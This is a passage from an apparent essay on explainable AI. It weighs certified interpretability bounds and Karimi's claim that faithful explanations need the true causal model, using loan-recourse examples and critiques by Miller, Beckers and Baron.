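Researchers often report accuracy as a single number from a few thousand swaps. They may also watch the results come in and stop when the number looks good, which makes it unreliable. Asiaee's method states in advance which inputs and interventions a claim covers, then gives a range for the true score. For a number of tests n that is fixed beforehand, the score is within ε of the measured value with probability at least 1 − δ if

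n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This requires 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence. Asiaee also gives ranges that stay valid when someone checks the results repeatedly and stops early. In the experiments, the version that adapts to how much the scores vary often needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simpler one.

One experiment compressed a network for reading handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped the values of some of those 256 units between two images and compared the small network's answer with the original's. The result depended heavily on how many units were swapped.

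| Chance of swapping each unit | Agreement with the original network |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 68.9% |

Both figures are for the same compressed network. With the milder swaps, 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement, but no compression method reached that level with the stronger swaps. An accuracy score therefore means little unless it is reported with the swaps used to measure it.

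Asiaee also tested circuits in the language model GPT-2 Small for naming who received something. After corrupting the sentence, the researcher restored parts of the model to their normal values and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. A circuit of 13 attention heads, the components that move information between positions, recovered 97.2%, and a circuit of three heads recovered 96.4%. Certifying at least 95% recovery took 357 tests for the larger circuit and 840 for the smaller one.

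Asiaee stresses that certifying a score doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. With enough tests, a parasite feature that passed nearly every swap would get a certificate too.

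## Whether a faithful explanation needs a causal model

Researchers have caught many false explanations by intervening on a system, for example by editing an application, re-running an agent or overwriting part of a network. Karimi makes a much stronger claim, that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the true causal model, which alone could settle their disputes. Explaining an AI system would then mean searching for that model, and methods such as LIME would be rough approximations to it.

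### Karimi's argument

Karimi starts with six questions that people ask about AI systems and sorts them by what it takes to answer them.

| Questions | What an answer requires |
|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? | Observation |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Why did the model make this decision? Why would it have decided differently on another input? | Counterfactuals |

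The argument has three premises:

1. Questions about AI systems are observational, interventional or counterfactual.
2. The true causal model answers all six questions.
3. Any other model gets at least one of them wrong.

Karimi concludes that explanation is a search for the true model, and presents the second and third premises as theorems. In both theorems, an answer is accurate and complete only if it exactly matches the true model's prediction. The sufficiency theorem assumes that the true model has no loops and no unmeasured common causes. The necessity theorem applies to every model that differs from the true one in an equation or in the probabilities of its background conditions.

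The first premise is mostly right, but some questions are about purpose. In Miller's example, the reason the program didn't choose "octopus" is that its job is to classify arthropods. That is a fact about what its designers wanted, and a causal model of the program need not include it.

### What the true model leaves open

The sufficiency theorem could hardly be false under Karimi's definition of a correct answer, because anyone who has the true model also has its predictions. Karimi replies that the theorem sets an ideal. Statisticians similarly define the best possible classifier, which they almost never have, and measure real classifiers against it.

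This is a fair defence, but even as an ideal, the true model doesn't answer every "why" question. We know all the equations of Bank 3, yet Halpern's definition and the NESS test still give different answers about what caused Alice's refusal there, so someone also has to choose a definition of "cause".

The facts of a case may also be consistent with several sets of background conditions. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where even the true equations give only a probability distribution over what would have happened to one person.

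The true model is enough to make an explanation true, but the explanation may still be useless to the person asking, as the full computation of a neural network would be. Karimi accepts that even a perfect model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use, and that no single set of concepts is correct for everyone. Much of the difficulty is in this translation, where rival explanations can pass the same tests.

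### Models that no question can tell apart

The necessity theorem depends on an assumption that contains most of its conclusion. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. If a correct answer is whatever the true model predicts, it follows immediately that every other model answers at least one question wrongly. The rest of the proof describes how people without causal information can go wrong on each question, which doesn't show that every inaccurate model gives wrong answers.

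The assumption is also false in general. The loan model had the equation balance = 0.3 × salary + u₂, with u₂ in dollars. Suppose another model measures the same background condition in cents:

balance = 0.3 × salary + v / 100

The two models have different equations and different background probabilities, but they always give the same answers. For the applicant in that example, u₂ is 2,500 and v is 250,000, and both models predict the same balance at any other salary.

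*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes the general case, in which two models agree on every counterfactual question if a reversible relabelling of the background values turns one into the other. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) treats such models as identical for answering counterfactual questions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that models can agree on every counterfactual question and still have different graphs.

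Karimi considers models that fit the same data but have arrows pointing in different directions, and notes that interventions can tell them apart. This doesn't help with the dollars-and-cents example, where the arrows are the same. The obvious fix is to require only a model equivalent to the true one. The theorem would then be correct but almost empty, because a model that isn't equivalent to the true one gives a wrong answer somewhere by definition.

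The 2020 paper by Karimi and colleagues shows that, in general, no amount of data can guarantee that advice will work for a particular person without the true causal equations. The exception is advice to change something that has no effect on the other inputs.

The proof uses two models that no experiment can distinguish. In a simpler pair of the same kind, half of the applicants are type 1 and half are type 2, and the lender offers a budgeting course.

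| Who saves enough? | Model A, no course | Model A, course | Model B, no course | Model B, course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Type 2 | no | no | no | yes |

In both models, half of applicants save enough whether or not they take the course, so a perfect randomised trial would give the same result in either case. But an applicant who skipped the course and didn't save enough must be type 2. The course would have helped this person under model B but made no difference under model A.

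*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that when the background variables are independent, the data and the correct arrows determine the results of every intervention, but not how one person's outcome with the course relates to the same person's outcome without it, a relation nobody can observe.

Which model is right matters for advice only if an applicant's type is a lasting trait. If it is more like luck, drawn anew each year, the course makes no difference to anyone's chances in either model.

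### Answering one question at a time

Even a repaired necessity theorem would show only that a wrong model fails on some question, which may not be the one someone asks. Suppose an auditor mistakenly uses Bank 2's equations as a model of Bank 1. The auditor will still correctly predict who gets a loan, and that Alice would not have got one even if she were male. The mistake matters only for questions about the steps in Bank 1's decision, such as whether it looked at her credit.

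*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) proposes a rival view in which explanations summarize a function, much as an average summarizes data. On this view, each summary answers one specific question, so researchers should state which question their method answers instead of looking for one correct explanation. Doing so would have prevented some of the disputes about SHAP.

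Karimi partly agrees, granting that attributions may be enough for detecting patterns, biases and anomalies. For example, LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". This finding is causal, because it implies that deleting the word would change the output. But an engineer can test that by deleting the word, without a complete causal model of the classifier or of how people write newsgroup messages. Likewise, an investigator can delete a hidden instruction and re-run an agent without knowing the equations for everything else the agent does.

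So Karimi is right that many claims about AI systems are causal, but testing one of them doesn't require the whole causal model.

### An applicant who is told to raise her income

Karimi's theorems refer to a single true model, but Karimi assigns questions about data to a model of the world and questions about mechanisms to a model of the system. We can join the two models, as in the loan example, where equations for salary and savings supply the inputs to the program's rule. But we know the program's rule exactly and can only estimate how people save.

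An explanation can describe the program correctly but be wrong about the world, or the reverse. For example, the applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank might ask what would have got her the loan.

| Answer | If a clerk changes only this field | If she makes this change in her life |
|---|---|---|
| A salary of $100,000 | Granted | Granted, but she needed only $85,000 |
| A salary of $85,000 | Refused | Granted if she keeps saving as before |
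| A balance of $30,000 | Granted | Granted if her salary doesn't fall |
| A balance of $45,000 | Granted | Granted whatever her salary |

"You needed to earn $100,000" is faithful to the program but overstates what she has to do. "You needed to earn $85,000" is good advice, although it misdescribes how the program treats the salary field. The guarantee in the last row follows from the program's rule alone, without an equation for how she saves, but it requires $20,000 more in the bank.

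Advice based only on the program can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues, who devised the loan example, describe a team that wants a better rice harvest. A program predicts that planting in a higher field would improve the harvest if everything else stayed the same. But moving uphill also lowers the temperature, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

Beckers points out that advice based on a causal model of the world can fail too, if the listener doesn't know its assumptions. Suppose an applicant with a salary of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 learns that these are enough for a loan. This is true because the savings equation gives a balance of $40,000. The applicant concludes that the balance doesn't matter, spends $20,000 of it, and the bank refuses the loan.

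Beckers proposes stating which variables must keep their current values and which the listener must not interfere with. For the first applicant, the explanation would be that $85,000 is enough if her initial deposit is still $2,500 and she doesn't interfere with her savings. This makes the explanation true and safe to act on. Beckers also proves that several definitions of a sufficient explanation are equivalent when no input affects another, which is why this problem doesn't arise when a clerk edits separate fields on a form.

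An actual cause can guide action even when changing it alone would make no difference. Beckers imagines a successful loan applicant with a salary of $250,000 and savings of $125,000. She would also have got the loan with a salary of $200,000 and the same savings. But only the higher salary is enough by itself, so she should know this if she plans to change jobs and spend her savings.

### When the causal model is wrong

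In practice, someone has to learn the world's equations from data or guess them. Karimi lists several obstacles to learning them. Hidden common causes can create false arrows in the causal graph, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited data are often consistent with several graphs.

A mistaken causal model can do more damage than an attribution because it implies that certain actions would work. In the safety deposit box example, a program trained on data that omitted savings might draw an arrow from boxes to loans. That arrow implies that renting a box would help an applicant, whereas an applicant who saw only a high attribution score for the box might doubt it.

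Karimi and colleagues measured how often such errors lead to bad advice. They simulated loan applications with seven variables, including education, income and savings. They gave one method the true equations. They told the others only which variables affected which, so those methods had to learn the rest from data. The table gives the results when the lender used a linear classifier. Cost is the size of the recommended change, as a percentage of each variable's range.

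| What the advice was based on | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of learned linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of learned flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| An average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Estimated effects on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The two methods that relied on a single best guess usually failed with this classifier but did much better with others. The methods in the last two rows succeeded partly because they left a safety margin, which required people to make larger changes. These results support using a causal model, but it need not be the true one, since an approximate model can give good advice if it accounts for its own uncertainty. Every method started with the correct arrows, which made the task easier.

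Karimi also argues for partial causal models because, when circumstances change, usually only one mechanism changes. If people started saving 20% of their salaries instead of 30%, the relationship between salary and loan approval would change, but the program's rule would not. Someone who had modelled saving and the program's rule separately would have to correct only the equation for saving.

### Choosing which causes to mention

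A true causal account may contain far too much. Miller discusses a story used in psychology experiments, in which Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes. When participants imagined how the accident might not have happened, they tended to change whatever was unusual. In versions where Mr Jones took an unusual route home, they changed the route, and in versions where he left early, they changed the time. Participants who took the side of the truck driver's family focused more on the driver's actions.

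These people could all agree on the causal model and still give different explanations. Miller therefore distinguishes finding causes from explaining, which also involves choosing the causes that matter to the listener. A graph of every cause doesn't show which ones those are. People also tend to prefer causes that are recent, intentional or under someone's control.

Contrast is a more principled way to choose. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where the alternative happened. If someone asks why a program labelled one picture a fly and another a beetle, six legs can't be the answer because both animals have six. The number of eyes could explain it, since flies have five and beetles have two in Miller's simplified table of arthropods. The applicant who earns $75,000 might ask why her neighbour got a loan on the same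 salary and she didn't. If the neighbour had $30,000 in the bank, the answer is the balance. Lipton adds that we can often answer such a question without knowing all the causes, which is another reason not to insist on a complete model.

Selection makes an explanation useful, but it can also make a misleading one more convincing. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way, but a lender could easily abuse that advice.

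### Whether counterfactuals give causal understanding

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, distinguishes actually understanding something from feeling that one understands it. Someone understands why a model gave an output only if they have true beliefs about what caused it. Baron asks whether people get such beliefs from the usual counterfactual explanations, which list the smallest changes to the input that would have changed the output.

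Baron's test for a cause comes from the philosopher James Woodward. An input is a cause if some change to it alone would change the output. If several inputs have to change together, each is part of a cause. By this standard, a counterfactual explanation always contains some causal information, because it describes a change that would have altered the output.

A list of the smallest changes that would have altered a decision may leave causes out. In one of Baron's examples, Alex suspects that a bank refused him a loan because of his race. The bank measures changes so that any change of race counts as larger than a change to any other input. Race then never appears among the smallest changes, even if changing it would have got Alex the loan. Everything the bank tells him is true, but it omits the fact he needs to contest the decision.

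Baron recommends giving people one list of every cause and part of a cause, so they can understand and contest the decision, and another of practical changes they could make. In another of Baron's examples, a bank would have lent to an applicant named Sara if she had been six years younger. That fact belongs on the first list because it shows that the model uses her age, but not on the second because she can't change her age.

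The complete list may take a lot of computation to produce. Sara's application has only six inputs, but they form 63 possible groups, each with many combinations of values. Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible for real models.

The list is also complete only for the inputs. For Alice, gender and credit would appear as parts of a single cause at both Bank 1 and Bank 2, so the list wouldn't show which one each bank had acted on.

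Beckers describes a company that hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. A religious candidate would not have got the job by having different beliefs, so by Baron's test, none of the inputs caused the rejection. Yet Billy rejected the candidate for being religious. Beckers would judge fairness by actual causes, including the route through which they acted, and so would count this process as unfair. That judgment requires a causal model of the steps in the process, though not of the whole world.

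### Objects, forces and stories

Karimi also discusses the objection that structural causal models are a poor match for how people think. People understand physical events in terms of objects, forces and properties such as weight and friction. They ask what would have happened if an object hadn't been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. These questions are awkward to express with a fixed list of variables, and the second also needs a standard of reasonable behaviour, which equations for the events don't provide.

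There is good evidence that people use counterfactuals to reason about causes. Miller describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants watched two balls collide and said what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed them following the path a ball would have taken. They worked out the counterfactual by imagining moving objects, not by solving equations for named variables.

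The objection is therefore to one way of writing down causal claims, not to causal explanation itself. Karimi accepts that structural causal models are only one possible framework and suggests adding more abstract layers that match people's concepts, but considers this an open problem. Simulators partly solve it for physical systems. With the simulated cars, the simulator already contained the physics, so an engineer could explain a crash by pointing to an obstacle without writing an equation for every movement of the car.
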